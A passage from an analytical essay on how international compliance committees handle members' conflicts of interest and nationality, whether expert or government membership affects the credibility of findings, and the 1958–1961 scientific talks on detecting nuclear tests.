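| London Protocol group | A member has a conflict in a matter involving the country that nominated her | Take no part in considering the matter |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Members stay out of their own country's case | Take no part in examining her country's report or drafting the conclusions; on individual complaints, no discussion at all, even informal |
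| Montreal Protocol committee | An involved party may not draft or adopt the recommendations | Her country holds the seat; its representative may explain its position but must leave the recommendation to others |
| Kyoto committee | Rule 4 does not mention nationality | Take part, unless she discloses a conflict or the full committee excuses her |
| Paris committee | The conflict rule covers personal and financial interests | Probably take part |

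The Aarhus rule dates from the committee's first meeting, in 2003, and UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005) repeated it to the parties. The rule is easier to defend there than it would be elsewhere, because the Aarhus practice excludes serving officials. A professor who is a citizen of the country under review does not work for its government, and she may be the only member who can read the disputed law in the original language.

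The London Protocol's group decides recusal by which country nominated the member, which is usually but not always the member's own. If Norway nominated a Danish professor, the rule would keep her out of a Norwegian case but let her judge a Danish one. This makes sense if the concern is that she feels indebted to the country that nominated her or hopes it will nominate her again, but less sense if the concern is loyalty to her own country.

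Members of the Human Rights Committee serve in a personal capacity, as Aarhus members do, but they may not take part in their own countries' cases. The reason given in their 1998 guidelines, which UNFCCC quotes, is that only a few states can have a national on the committee at any time, and the rest would suspect those states of getting better treatment if members helped judge their own countries. This suspicion could arise even if no member was biased. The committee on discrimination against women follows the same practice.

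The Kyoto committee discussed conflicts of interest while its rules of procedure were still in draft. In UNFCCC's *Compiled comments on the draft rules of procedure* (2006), Mark Berman of the facilitative branch asked whether a member should be "excused from voting" and replaced by her alternate when the committee discussed her own country, or whether serving in a "personal capacity" made this unnecessary. One could argue that it does, because a member who serves as an individual does not represent her country, and excusing her would treat her as if she did.

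A committee member who takes no instructions from her government may still care how her country is seen abroad. An Argentine professor, for example, may find it unpleasant to sign a finding against Argentina, and her neighbours may dislike that she signed it. Studies of international judges suggest that some favour their own states.

Berman's version of the draft also extended the duty of disclosure to the "appearance of a conflict of interest". The final rule covers apparent conflicts but does not answer his question about nationality. The committee's 2010 understanding suggests that members could stay, since if belonging to a country's negotiating delegation is not in itself a conflict, merely being its citizen can hardly be one.

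Members of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee must "promptly disclose and recuse themselves" from decisions that may affect their personal or financial interests, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the committee to facilitate implementation and promote compliance* (2022). A separate rule requires them to disclose anything that might be incompatible with their objectivity, independence or impartiality, and to stay out of the matter.

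Under a footnote, the committee should apply that separate rule "in a manner that respects their duties and conduct as civil servants". Suppose the professor's seat were held by an official whose own department was late with the country's climate plan. She would have no money at stake, and she could cite the footnote to argue against recusing herself.

A strict nationality rule would also have been awkward for the Paris committee because so many parties were late with their new climate plans. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025), 130 of 195 parties had not submitted theirs by 2 October 2025. If the twelve members' countries were typical, eight of them were late. By July 2026, the number of parties yet to submit had fallen to 45 of 194, which on the same assumption would include about three of the twelve members' countries.

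Recusal works when a case concerns one country, but much less well when a committee is making policy. An official could easily leave the room while the others agreed on a letter to her government. Much of the committee's work, though, concerns all countries at once. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that in July 2026 the committee was discussing criteria for which errors in national reports are "significant and persistent" enough to take up. Every member's country has an interest in those criteria, so that interest isn't a reasonable ground for a member to withdraw.

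### The British complaint of 2009

In 2009 the Aarhus committee was considering complaints from the public about the United Kingdom. At its twenty-fourth meeting, a committee member's husband spoke as an observer about two of the complaints, and nobody told those present about the marriage. The British government alleged a conflict of interest.

According to the UNFCCC's account, the committee asked the member for her view. She did not think that an observer's public remarks created a conflict, but she offered to withdraw because the British government had questioned the committee's procedures and reputation. Her colleagues met without her and drafted a statement saying that she should take no part in preparing the findings on the two complaints or, "as a further precaution", on a third. At the next meeting they read it out and invited comments from the government, the complainants and observers.

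The government wanted to know what she had already done. The committee confirmed that she had joined a brief first discussion of the substance of the two complaints in closed session, but said it had been too preliminary to "taint" the eventual findings. The government disagreed, saying the incident had tainted any future findings on all three complaints. The committee kept its position and attached both statements to its report.

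The decision to remove her seems right. The Stockholm definition expressly includes a partner's interests, financial or otherwise, and a husband who speaks publicly in a case has at least shown an interest in it. Even if he had no influence on her, other people could reasonably wonder whether he did.

It is harder to say whether the findings were tainted. She had taken part in one short discussion, before her colleagues had drafted anything, and the government would see the draft findings and could point out any error. But only the committee knew what she had said in private, and it was judging its own conduct. The Aarhus procedure offers no appeal to anyone else. An outside official with access to the notes could have settled the question more convincingly.

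The British argument was weaker on the third complaint, because the committee had excluded the member only as a precaution and did not say that she had discussed the complaint's substance. Committees will exclude members as a precaution less often if doing so counts as evidence of bias.

The committee still ruled on British cases despite the dispute. By December 2010 it had published its final findings in a case about the Port of Tyne, probably the third complaint. The UK Human Rights Blog (2010) reported the findings and noted that the British environment ministry had recently completed a consultation on measures the government had taken. The ministry was evidently still working on the subject, but this does not show that it accepted the committee's view of the conflict.

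### Friends, nominations and officials

Two meetings after the husband's remarks, the same member disclosed that she knew a complainant's representative personally and had worked with that person several years earlier. The committee saw no conflict. Another member said he knew the government and the complainant in a different case, and both parties told the committee they did not object to his taking part.

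Environmental law is a small field and many specialists know one another, so a committee that excluded every member who knew one of the parties would soon run out of members. Asking both sides whether they object to a member taking part is a practical solution, although a complainant who has just met the people judging her case may not feel free to say so.

The Aarhus committee's next case came up at its twenty-seventh meeting, when a member announced that Georgia had proposed him as a candidate for the new compliance committee of the pollutant registers protocol. He was then working on a complaint about Georgia, and he withdrew from the decision. The committee confirmed that it had not discussed the findings in that case since Georgia proposed him. Because he disclosed the proposal in time, the committee avoided the kind of argument about taint that had arisen in the British case.

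The Georgian example also shows that a government could use recusal to remove a member it dislikes from a case by offering her something. Under the Aarhus rule, a Georgian citizen could have judged the complaint, but a member whom Georgia had nominated for a post felt obliged to withdraw. The member was clearly right to do so, and there is no sign that Georgia intended this result. A committee could discourage the tactic by asking governments not to nominate its members for other posts while it is considering their cases.

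Recusal helps least when the conflict is permanent, as it was for the government officials on the Basel committee. Because their ministries had views on most matters, some officials would have had to recuse themselves most of the time. The parties to a treaty can deal with this only by choosing different members or by openly accepting that members represent their governments.

### How strict recusal should be

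The case for a strict recusal rule rests on the old principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A biased member may sincerely believe she is fair, so her own assurance is weak evidence. Colleagues who have worked with her for years may be reluctant to challenge it. A fixed rule spares them that argument and lets her step aside without admitting that she would have been unfair. It also protects her from pressure by her own government, which gains nothing by lobbying a member who has no say in the case.

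Recusal can deprive a committee of useful knowledge. Members of the Aarhus committee sometimes work as consultants and help countries write their environmental laws. The committee agreed that this was not in itself a conflict of interest, but that it could become one if the same law later came under review. The member who helped write the law may understand it better than anyone else on the committee.

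When a member recuses herself from reviewing a law she helped draft, the government can still send lawyers to explain it, and the committee can consult outside experts. The committee does lose a colleague it trusts to say when the government's lawyers are wrong. But if she stayed, she would be judging her own work, and might be slow to see that a clause she drafted breaks the treaty.

A strict rule can also leave a committee short of members. When the secretariat reported Croatia's complaint, it invited the Kyoto committee to consider acting on Kuokkanen and "any other relevant member or alternate member". A rule excluding everyone who had served on a delegation like his might have removed several Europeans from the case. Their alternates, who normally come from the same regions, might have had the same tie.

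Governments can also use challenges as a tactic. A party that expects to lose can withhold its objection until it sees the decision, or keep asking for another member to leave. Kyoto's deadline for objections deals with the first tactic, but it leaves the party to find conflicts in time. The Kyoto committee held that Croatia had the facts about Kuokkanen by the time it received the decision on preliminary examination, but Croatia would have had to find them by comparing the committee's membership with the list of delegates to a conference three years earlier. A strict deadline would be fairer if members had to publish their past delegations and clients when they took office, as the ozone panel's experts publish their interests.

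Most of these drawbacks come from poor preparation rather than from recusal itself. A committee with alternates from different countries, public disclosures and an early deadline can keep members out of their own countries' cases. A committee of eight or nine without alternates has to be more selective about recusal. It could still let a member with a conflict answer factual questions in open session, where the government and the complainant can correct her, and have her leave before drafting begins.

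Even a strict recusal rule can address only complaints about individual members. In a 2003 decision, the UN committee on racial discrimination expressed concern about an Israeli order restricting family reunification. Israel called the decision "highly politicized" and questioned the good faith of the committee's entire treatment of Israel, but did not ask any member to step aside. The committee strongly rejected the charge, which it could not have resolved by recusing anyone.

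## Whether membership affects the credibility of findings

People use the word "credibility" to mean that observers believe a finding, that the accused state accepts it, or that the state changes its conduct. Each can happen without the others. Israel rejected the racial discrimination committee's decision, but that does not show whether other governments believed the decision or whether Israel later changed its order.

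In 2021, the other parties to the Aarhus Convention backed a decision on Belarus that Belarus rejected. In 2025, the EU changed its state aid rules before the parties had endorsed the finding against it. A government can also accept a finding and take credit for doing so without changing its conduct.

The choice of members may affect credibility differently for different audiences. A newspaper editor in a distant country would probably trust a professor with no stake in the dispute. The accused government may care more about what its allies think, and may change its conduct only when criticized by someone who can harm its interests.

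### When a biased expert is worth believing

A finding can be more convincing from a biased source than from a neutral expert if it goes against the source's own side. The political scientist Randall Calvert developed this idea in 1985 to explain why a leader might sensibly consult an adviser who openly favours one option. If even that adviser recommends against the option, the leader has good reason to think it is a bad one.

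Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to mediators in 2003. A mediator who warns a government that its opponent is ready to fight is more convincing if the mediator is on that government's side. A neutral mediator who only wants peace might give the same warning whether or not it was true.

Suppose, for example, that a state has promised to close a chemical plant, and there is a 30% chance that it is still running the plant in secret. A compliance committee could ask a neutral expert, one from the accused state or one from a rival state to examine the evidence. All three make mistakes, but the two national experts tend to err in their own governments' favour.

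| Expert | Reports a breach when there is one | Reports a breach when there is none | Chance of a breach if the expert reports one | Chance of a breach if the expert reports none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| From the accused state | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |
| From a rival state | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

The last two columns come from counting outcomes in 100 cases like this one, with the state in breach in 30 of them. The neutral expert correctly reports 24 of the breaches but also accuses 14 of the 70 innocent states, so 24 of 38 reports are right, or 63%. The accused state's expert reports only nine breaches but makes less than one false accusation on average, so a report from this expert raises the chance that the state is in breach to 93%. The rival's expert reports nearly every breach but also accuses 42 innocent states, so observers learn little from the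 accusation.

Observers learn much more when the rival's expert reports no breach. That report lowers the chance of a breach to 5%, further than the same report from the neutral expert can. A report of no breach from the accused state's expert lowers it only to 23%, because that expert clears the state so readily.

A committee might include both national experts and issue a finding only when they agree. If they judge independently, a joint finding raises the probability that a breach occurred to 95%, but the committee catches only 28.5% of breaches. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, whose experts came from rival states, faced the same trade-off.

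If the accused state's expert reports a breach, that alone raises the chance of a breach to 93%, so the rival's expert adds little by agreeing. The pair is more useful for clearing a state, since the chance falls to about 4% if both report no breach. But they disagree in 62% of cases, nearly always because the rival's expert alleges a breach and the other denies it. The chance is then 32%, almost the same as before they reported.

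A neutral third member would help most in these cases. When the national experts split in the usual way, the chance of a breach is 32%. It rises to 66% if the neutral expert reports a breach and falls to 11% if they report none. So even on a theory that favours biased sources, a committee would want a neutral member as well.

These results depend on the experts judging separately. If both national experts rely on the same falsified factory records, they will both clear a guilty state, and their agreement will mislead people. The experts may also bargain, with one dropping an accusation in return for help on another case.

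Observers must also agree on how biased each expert is. Supporters of the accused state may think that the rival's expert would allege a breach whatever the evidence, in which case the allegation should not change their minds. A government also has more reason than anyone to prevent an honest report by its own expert if it understands how damaging the report would be, so that expert needs strong protection from pressure.

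Secret votes make it harder for a government to punish an expert on the committee, but they can also reduce the benefit of having her there, because they hide any vote she casts against her own side. Consensus avoids some of this difficulty because everyone can see that all the members agreed.

### Experts and governments reviewing the same countries

The UN human rights system allows a fairly direct comparison of expert and government reviewers, because both review the same countries. The experts sit on the treaty bodies. Governments review one another in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which each UN member in turn spends three and a half hours answering the others' questions and hearing their recommendations. A treaty body adopts its recommendations by consensus, whereas each UPR recommendation carries the name of the government that made it.

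Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, compared the treaty bodies with the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) through an online survey and 40 interviews with diplomats and committee members who had taken part. A large majority of those she asked about the treaty bodies thought that the committees gave an accurate picture of a country's record "to a large extent" or "completely". Only half said the same of the UPR. One interviewee thought that if the country names were removed from the UPR reports on Finland and China, readers would struggle to tell which country respected human rights more, but that they could tell from the treaty bodies' reports.

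Most respondents thought the UPR put substantial pressure on governments, both from their peers and from the public. Only a little over a third thought the treaty bodies exerted that much public pressure. One interviewee said it is easier to reject a recommendation from an expert than one backed by Germany or the United States. Another said that a government with little interest in human rights forgets a treaty body's review after leaving the room, but can't forget the UPR "because it becomes political".

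So people who know both systems believe the experts more but think governments have more influence over a reluctant state. Carraro measured each system's reputation among participants rather than its results, and some participants were rating their own work. For example, 77% of committee members thought the treaty bodies' recommendations were largely or completely practicable, compared with 53% of diplomats.

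It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from membership. Interviewees attributed the UPR's pressure partly to the fact that each recommendation carries the name of the government that made it, but a committee of governments doesn't have to work that way. The Montreal Protocol's committee adopts its recommendations collectively, so a country can reject one without offending a particular ally. Interviewees also said that campaign groups found the UPR easier to use because its documents, including the list of recommendations a government has accepted, are easy to find.

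The better reputation of expert committees suffers when they contradict each other. In 2014 the Committee against Torture told Sweden that it should always be able to prosecute torture, however long ago it happened. A few years later the Human Rights Committee recommended a time limit suited to the gravity of the crime. Carraro, in *When Recommendations Collide*, which draws on 22 interviews, reports that such contradictions damage expert committees more than they damage the UPR, because people expect governments to disagree but expect experts to give consistent advice. Some governments use the contradictions to cast doubt on the treaty bodies.

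Carraro wrote in a post for Maastricht University that her interviewees considered academics more objective than members with close government ties. When outsiders notice that some members are less expert or less independent than others, the whole committee may lose credibility. If so, one doubtful appointment harms the other members too, which may help explain why the Aarhus chair was ready to resign over a single nominee in 2025.

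The experts' reputation for objectivity may be partly undeserved. foraus mentions a study in which the Committee against Torture tended to review allies of the United States more favourably. This would be evidence of bias only if the allies treated prisoners no better than other countries did. Kahn-Nisser, who studied the same committee's criticism of states, suggests that international organisations may have a motive for bias because they depend on money from their member states and have to consider those states' interests.

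### Criticism from friends and adversaries

The UPR also shows how governments respond to politically close and distant critics. Terman and Voeten, in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), analysed all 41,066 recommendations from its first twenty sessions. They measured how close two governments were by comparing their votes in the UN General Assembly, and graded each recommendation from 1, for praise or a trivial request, to 3, for a demand that the country change its behaviour. Countries accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations but only 56% of the most demanding.

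Governments made milder recommendations to governments they were friendly with. When two governments were closer by one standard deviation (a statistical measure of spread), the average severity of the recommendations fell by 0.13 points on the three-point scale. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated it on its human rights record, three years before a popular uprising drove out its president.

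But friends sometimes made serious criticisms, and countries were more likely to accept them. Military allies addressed 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind to one another. Comparing recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects, Terman and Voeten found that a country was six percentage points more likely to accept one from a government that was one standard deviation closer, and eight points more likely if the recommendation was of the most demanding kind. Countries were also about five points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government that sold them weapons. The results for military alliances and foreign aid were less consistent.

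This resembles the invented example, in which the accused state's own expert was the most convincing accuser. Terman and Voeten argue that governments dismiss an enemy's criticism as an attempt to damage their reputation, but take a friend's seriously because the friend had reasons to keep quiet. But governments may accept a friend's criticism for reasons that have little to do with believing it. A government usually knows whether its police torture prisoners, and Terman and Voeten note that UPR recommendations rarely reveal new abuses. The government learns from a friend's criticism that the friend cares enough to risk a quarrel. The result for arms suppliers fits this explanation, because a supplier can stop selling.

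States may also accept more recommendations from friends because friends ask for easier things. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (Terman and Byun, 2021) found that governments tend to criticise adversaries on topics that threaten the regime's power and legitimacy, and friends on safer topics. Terman and Voeten allowed for this by sorting recommendations into eight subjects, but a single subject such as free speech can include both training for journalists and the release of an opposition leader. The gap in acceptance was larger among the most demanding recommendations, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

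In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman adds survey experiments and case studies to the international data. She concludes that adversaries are quick to condemn but often provoke a counterproductive response, while friends are the most effective critics but also the most reluctant. In 2020, however, experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign that unwelcome information makes people cling harder to their views. Experiments on friendly and hostile critics also cannot show whether people would believe a committee of professors more than one of officials.

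If a state's friends do have more influence over it, a compliance committee might gain by including one. Iran's seat on the Montreal committee, for instance, made it slightly harder for North Korea to describe the 2025 trade measure as the work of its enemies. But where a committee needs consensus, a lenient friend can weaken the whole finding. In the UPR, a lenient friend weakens only its own recommendations, and other governments can still be harsh.

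Acceptance matters more if governments then do what they have accepted. A study by the campaign group UPR Info, cited by Terman and Voeten, found that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations, compared with 19% of the others. Governments presumably prefer to accept what they already intend to do, so the gap does not show that acceptance changed anything. One of Carraro's interviewees praised North Korea for accepting more than a hundred recommendations in its second review after refusing them all in its first, although this was diplomatic progress and not an improvement in its prisons.

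*International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025) uses a better method to measure changes in conduct. The UN Human Rights Council had drawn lots to decide when each country would be reviewed, so countries reviewed early should have resembled those still waiting. Any difference that appeared between them was probably due to the review.

Review made governments more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to put officials on trial for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions. Schmidt found no effect on respect for human rights overall. Governments apparently took steps that others could see and avoided those that might uncover further crimes. So review by governments can change what states do despite its favouritism, though not always in the way the reviewers want. The lottery decided when a country faced review but not who reviewed it, so it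 cannot show whether experts would have achieved more.

### Judges and their home states

When a court publishes individual votes, researchers can check whether judges who are meant to be independent favour their own countries. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed votes on that court, which hears disputes between states. They found strong evidence that judges favour both the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own.

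Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, looked for a broader political pattern by placing judges on a scale based on their votes in non-unanimous decisions up to January 2023. He did the same for countries based on their votes in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their home governments. A judge can share her country's outlook without taking instructions from it, so this is better evidence of partiality than of outside control. The study also gives little indication of how often politics affects the court's work as a whole, because unanimous decisions can't reveal such divisions.

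In a 2008 study of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, Erik Voeten found no evidence of systematic geopolitical bias, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. Part-time committee members may resemble these judges more than those with secure careers.

In the invented example, the accused state's expert made the finding more credible by agreeing with it, because everyone expected her to defend her government. Such bias is usually a reason for recusal, but a rule that bars members from their own countries' cases, like the Human Rights Committee's, also prevents them from publicly agreeing with a finding against their own state.

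Whether that chance is worth keeping depends on how the committee decides. If a majority can adopt a finding and members can publish dissents, a member who favours her own state does little harm, because her colleagues can outvote her and readers can discount her opinion. If the committee needs consensus, she can delay the finding or weaken it. The International Court of Justice, which decides by majority, allows judges to sit in their own countries' cases and lets a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench choose one for the case.

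### How the Aarhus parties have received findings

The Aarhus committee has one of the longest records of any compliance committee. By March 2025 it had adopted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public, according to ClientEarth. The party concerned can accept the committee's recommendations at once. If it does not, by established practice the parties endorse the findings by consensus. ClientEarth credits the findings with legal changes in several countries, including limits on what people in the United Kingdom may have to pay when they bring an environmental case.

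The practice first broke down in 2017, when the EU would not agree to endorse a finding that it gave environmental groups too few ways to challenge decisions by its institutions. The parties postponed the decision until 2021. That year the EU amended its regulation, which Barritt and Leino-Sandberg count among the committee's successes. The EU then obtained a postponement in the state aid case, and ClientEarth said it was seeking "special treatment a second time". The vote on Belarus took place at the same meeting.

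These exceptions are few compared with the more than 90 findings, but the high rate of endorsement is weak evidence that governments believed the findings. The parties endorse almost everything, partly because each benefits from the custom of not singling out individual cases. In 2025 the Montreal parties likewise adopted all nine drafts from their committee, which is made up of governments. Endorsement rates therefore cannot show which kind of committee people find more credible.

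The EU's own cases are more informative because they involve the same party, the same committee and the same membership rules. The table follows the European Commission's account of the conclusions in the committee's 2025 reports.

| Subject of the finding | What the parties did | Had the EU complied by 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Public participation in national renewable energy plans | Endorsed it in 2014 | Partly |
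| Public participation in choosing cross-border energy projects | Endorsed it in 2021 | Not fully |
| Public participation when authorities update industrial permits | Endorsed it in 2021 | Yes, by amending a directive |
| The public's right to challenge state aid decisions | Postponed the decision in 2021 | Yes, by creating a review procedure |

Eleven years after the parties endorsed the finding on energy plans, the EU had still not done everything the committee asked, but it complied fully in the state aid case without any endorsement. The committee's membership rules can't explain the difference, since they were the same in all four cases. The required changes differed, and in the state aid case the EU also faced the 2025 deadline.

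A party can also accept a finding with conditions. The Commission proposed that the EU endorse the 2025 decision on the EU's compliance, but wanted the text to acknowledge the improvements the EU had made. On the energy projects, it proposed restating the EU's view that the EU already did some of what the committee said was missing.

The United Kingdom went further in November 2025. A month earlier, the committee had adopted findings on a 2017 complaint about the bill that prepared British law for leaving the EU. According to Day, in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, the committee criticised the UK for failing to ensure routine public consultation on draft environmental legislation. The British government indicated before the meeting that it would not endorse these findings. On the opening morning, it also rejected findings about the high cost of going to court and proposed postponing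 the findings on every party for four years.

Accounts of the EU's role differ. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that the EU supported the British proposal. The Council of the EU says that the EU and its member states asked to postpone only the most recent findings, and only until an extraordinary meeting in 2026. It says these findings were too long and complex for governments to assess in the time available.

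That complaint has some merit, because a few weeks is not long to work out how a finding would affect the way a parliament makes law. But the committee had kept to a timetable that the parties had used at six previous meetings. "We have played by your rules," its chair, Áine Ryall, told the parties. Eleanor Sharpston, another member, said that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them".

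The EU then changed its position, but the UK still refused, saying endorsement would amount to "constitutional upheaval". The parties agreed to postpone only the decision on the UK. The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations that might follow from the decisions on other countries.

In these accounts, the British government objected to the timing and content of the findings, not to the people who wrote them. A committee of officials that reached the same conclusions would probably have met the same refusal. Sharpston's criticism did not persuade the government either, although she is a British lawyer and could not easily be accused of hostility towards Britain.

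Independence may have mattered more in the argument with the other parties. Ryall and Sharpston could rebuke the assembled governments because neither answered to one. An official on the committee would have needed her ministry's permission, which the EU's 27 member states might have refused to their own nationals. The EU gave way after Ryall and Sharpston spoke, though it may also have had other reasons, since the proposal had surprised other delegations too.

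### Why the effect of membership is hard to isolate

Committees with different kinds of members differ in other ways that affect how governments receive their findings. Most Montreal findings rest on arithmetic that people can check, so they can believe the findings without trusting the committee. They cannot use arithmetic to check the Aarhus committee's judgment that a consultation was unfair. The Montreal committee can also recommend suspending trade. If governments obeyed it more often than the Aarhus committee, the reason might be the threat to trade or the clarity of the rules rather than who its members are.

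Governments choose the membership rules. They may accept independent experts only where a finding can do them little harm, which would make expert committees look weak. Or the governments that accept independent experts may be those that already intend to comply, which would make them look effective. Comparing compliance records across treaties cannot separate the effect of a committee's membership from the effect of these choices.

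An experiment could better test whether membership affects belief in a finding. Researchers could show people the same finding and vary only the description of the committee, so that some read that its members were professors, others that they were government officials, and others that they included an expert from the accused state or its rival. Any difference in belief would then come from the membership. But the participants would be members of the public, and a foreign ministry may respond quite differently.

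The parties to a treaty could test how membership affects conduct and the acceptance of findings by randomly assigning cases to panels of different composition, much as the Human Rights Council used a lottery to set the dates of its reviews. Finding enough cases would be difficult. Kyoto's enforcement branch had eight substantive cases, so if it had split them between two kinds of panel, each kind would have heard about four.

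## Experts from rival states in arms control and sanctions monitoring

Nobody has run such a trial with experts from rival states, but hostile governments have had their experts examine evidence together several times since 1958. These experts did different jobs. Inspectors visit a site and collect evidence, and other experts draft the factual report on what the evidence shows. A committee or agency then makes the finding, and governments usually decide the response.

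The risk a government takes by admitting a rival's expert depends on the expert's job. An inspector may learn military secrets unrelated to the treaty. An expert who drafts the report can leave out a laboratory result or exaggerate it. If the expert helps make the finding, their vote may decide whether the government is found in breach. If the expert helps decide the response, the rival government can use that role to punish an enemy or protect a friend.

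### The scientists at Geneva in 1958

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons, and many people wanted them to stop. A ban would do little good if a country could test in secret, so the Western and Soviet sides sent scientists to Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work out whether instruments could detect a secret test. There was no treaty yet, so the scientists had to write a factual report, not judge whether a country had broken the rules.

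Governments chose the scientists. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, led by the American physicist James Fisk. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, with Yevgeny Fedorov leading the Soviet one. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, that the three Soviet allies only presented papers the Soviets had apparently written. The conference took no votes, so both sides had to accept every conclusion.

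The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told his experts to treat the work as purely scientific. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, as a full member. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, suggests that many American scientists did not realise at first that diplomats would build on their conclusions.

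The Soviet scientists generally argued from theory that detection was easy, while the Western scientists argued from measurements that it was hard. Each view suited the government of the scientists who held it, because easier detection meant fewer foreigners on Soviet territory. The Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov amused the Western side by suggesting that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

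Evidence could still change the Soviet position. When the Soviets overestimated how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of past tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft with minor changes. For several weeks they also resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive dust, probably because they feared spying. They eventually agreed that a country could fly its own planes along fixed routes, with foreign observers on board.

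Neither side revealed how well its detection system worked. Fedorov came closest when he announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, although the United States had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32 but carried out only 30. The Western scientists concluded that the Soviets had not got their number by detecting explosions, but in some other way, perhaps by listening to American radio traffic from ships.

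Underground tests caused the most difficulty. An underground explosion pushes the earth outwards on every side, so the first movement each seismic station records should be a push, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The scientists agreed that at least five stations had to record this first movement clearly, so detecting smaller explosions required more stations. The table compares the networks they considered. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

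| Network | Control posts | Performance against underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, would identify 5% of one-kiloton explosions, 50% of five-kiloton ones and 90% of twenty-kiloton ones |
| Western calculation | About 650 | Would identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed system | 160 to 170 on land, and about 10 ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion |

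The Soviets wanted to fill the gaps in their network with existing seismic stations. The Western scientists would not rely on stations run entirely by the suspected country, because its staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching some wires.

To choose among these networks, the scientists had to decide how small a secret test had to be before governments could safely ignore it, and no measurement could settle that. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether the American government would accept the risk in the third system, but got no answer. The scientists agreed on that system anyway, and diplomats treated its size as fixed for the next three years. The experts had been sent to establish facts, but they made a policy decision because the American government had not made it.

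Scoville counted three major Soviet concessions: the flights, the 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, and on-site inspections of suspicious events. He concluded that the Soviet Union had no plans to cheat, partly because its scientists had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests. That reason is weak because, by Western estimates, the network they proposed would have identified only one in twenty underground tests of that size.

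The report was unanimous. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop American tests for a year once talks began.

### The deadlock of 1959

The 1958 conclusions about underground tests relied on a single explosion in Nevada in 1957. American tests in October 1958 suggested that the first movement of the ground was much harder to read than the scientists had thought. The American physicist Albert Latter also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in late 1959 to consider these problems, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading their delegations.

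The Soviet scientists eventually accepted Latter's theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Hans Bethe, who helped present it and favoured a test ban, later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied the Soviets would cheat on a huge scale.

They also disputed the instruments. In the second week, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as describing different seismographs. The Americans built one that followed the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version recorded the first movement much less clearly. Similar evidence had persuaded the Soviets in 1958, but this time they kept rejecting the data from the new American tests, saying that the instruments did not match those in the 1958 report.

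The scientists still had to propose rules for when an unexplained tremor would justify an inspection. The Americans objected that the Soviet rules would have classed two known American nuclear tests as earthquakes. Fedorov objected that the American rules would leave most tremors under suspicion. Fisk's side accepted this but said that no better rules were scientifically possible yet. After 21 meetings the group produced a short procedural report with four annexes. One listed agreed improvements to the equipment, and the other three set out the views of each delegation. Fedorov then attacked the Americans' scientific integrity in front of the diplomats.

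The stakes were higher than in 1958 because everyone now knew that a change in the seismic figures could mean more foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Nearly all the new data came from the United States and suggested a need for more inspectors, so the Soviets had some reason to be suspicious. Later research partly supported them. By 1962 American scientists had cut their estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes at least as strong as a two-kiloton explosion from about 600 to 170, which meant that far fewer tremors could be mistaken for tests. The earlier overestimate seems to have been an honest mistake, since it had been extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936.

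According to Jacobson and Stein, American officials now doubted that scientists could stay out of politics on such a subject. In 1962, eight countries outside the two alliances suggested that scientists should sit on the commission that would oversee a ban. Britain and the United States instead proposed a commission of states, each free to choose its own representative. American scientists still came to Geneva to explain the new data informally. They gradually won over the eight countries, but the Soviet Union and its allies derided the data.

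### The demand for three administrators

Meanwhile, the diplomats had been designing an organisation to run the control posts and send out inspectors. By early 1961 they had agreed that one impartial administrator would manage it under a commission of states. In April the Soviet Union accepted a Western plan to give each side four of the commission's eleven seats and uncommitted countries the other three.

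On 21 March, however, Tsarapkin had proposed replacing the administrator with a council of three: one from the Soviet bloc, one from the West and one from a neutral country. He said they would "act in agreement" but would not say whether they would vote. American officials assumed that nothing could happen unless all three agreed, according to the US State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, a memorandum from that April. The council would have managed the organisation rather than judged evidence, but on the American reading any member could have stopped an inspection before it produced any evidence.

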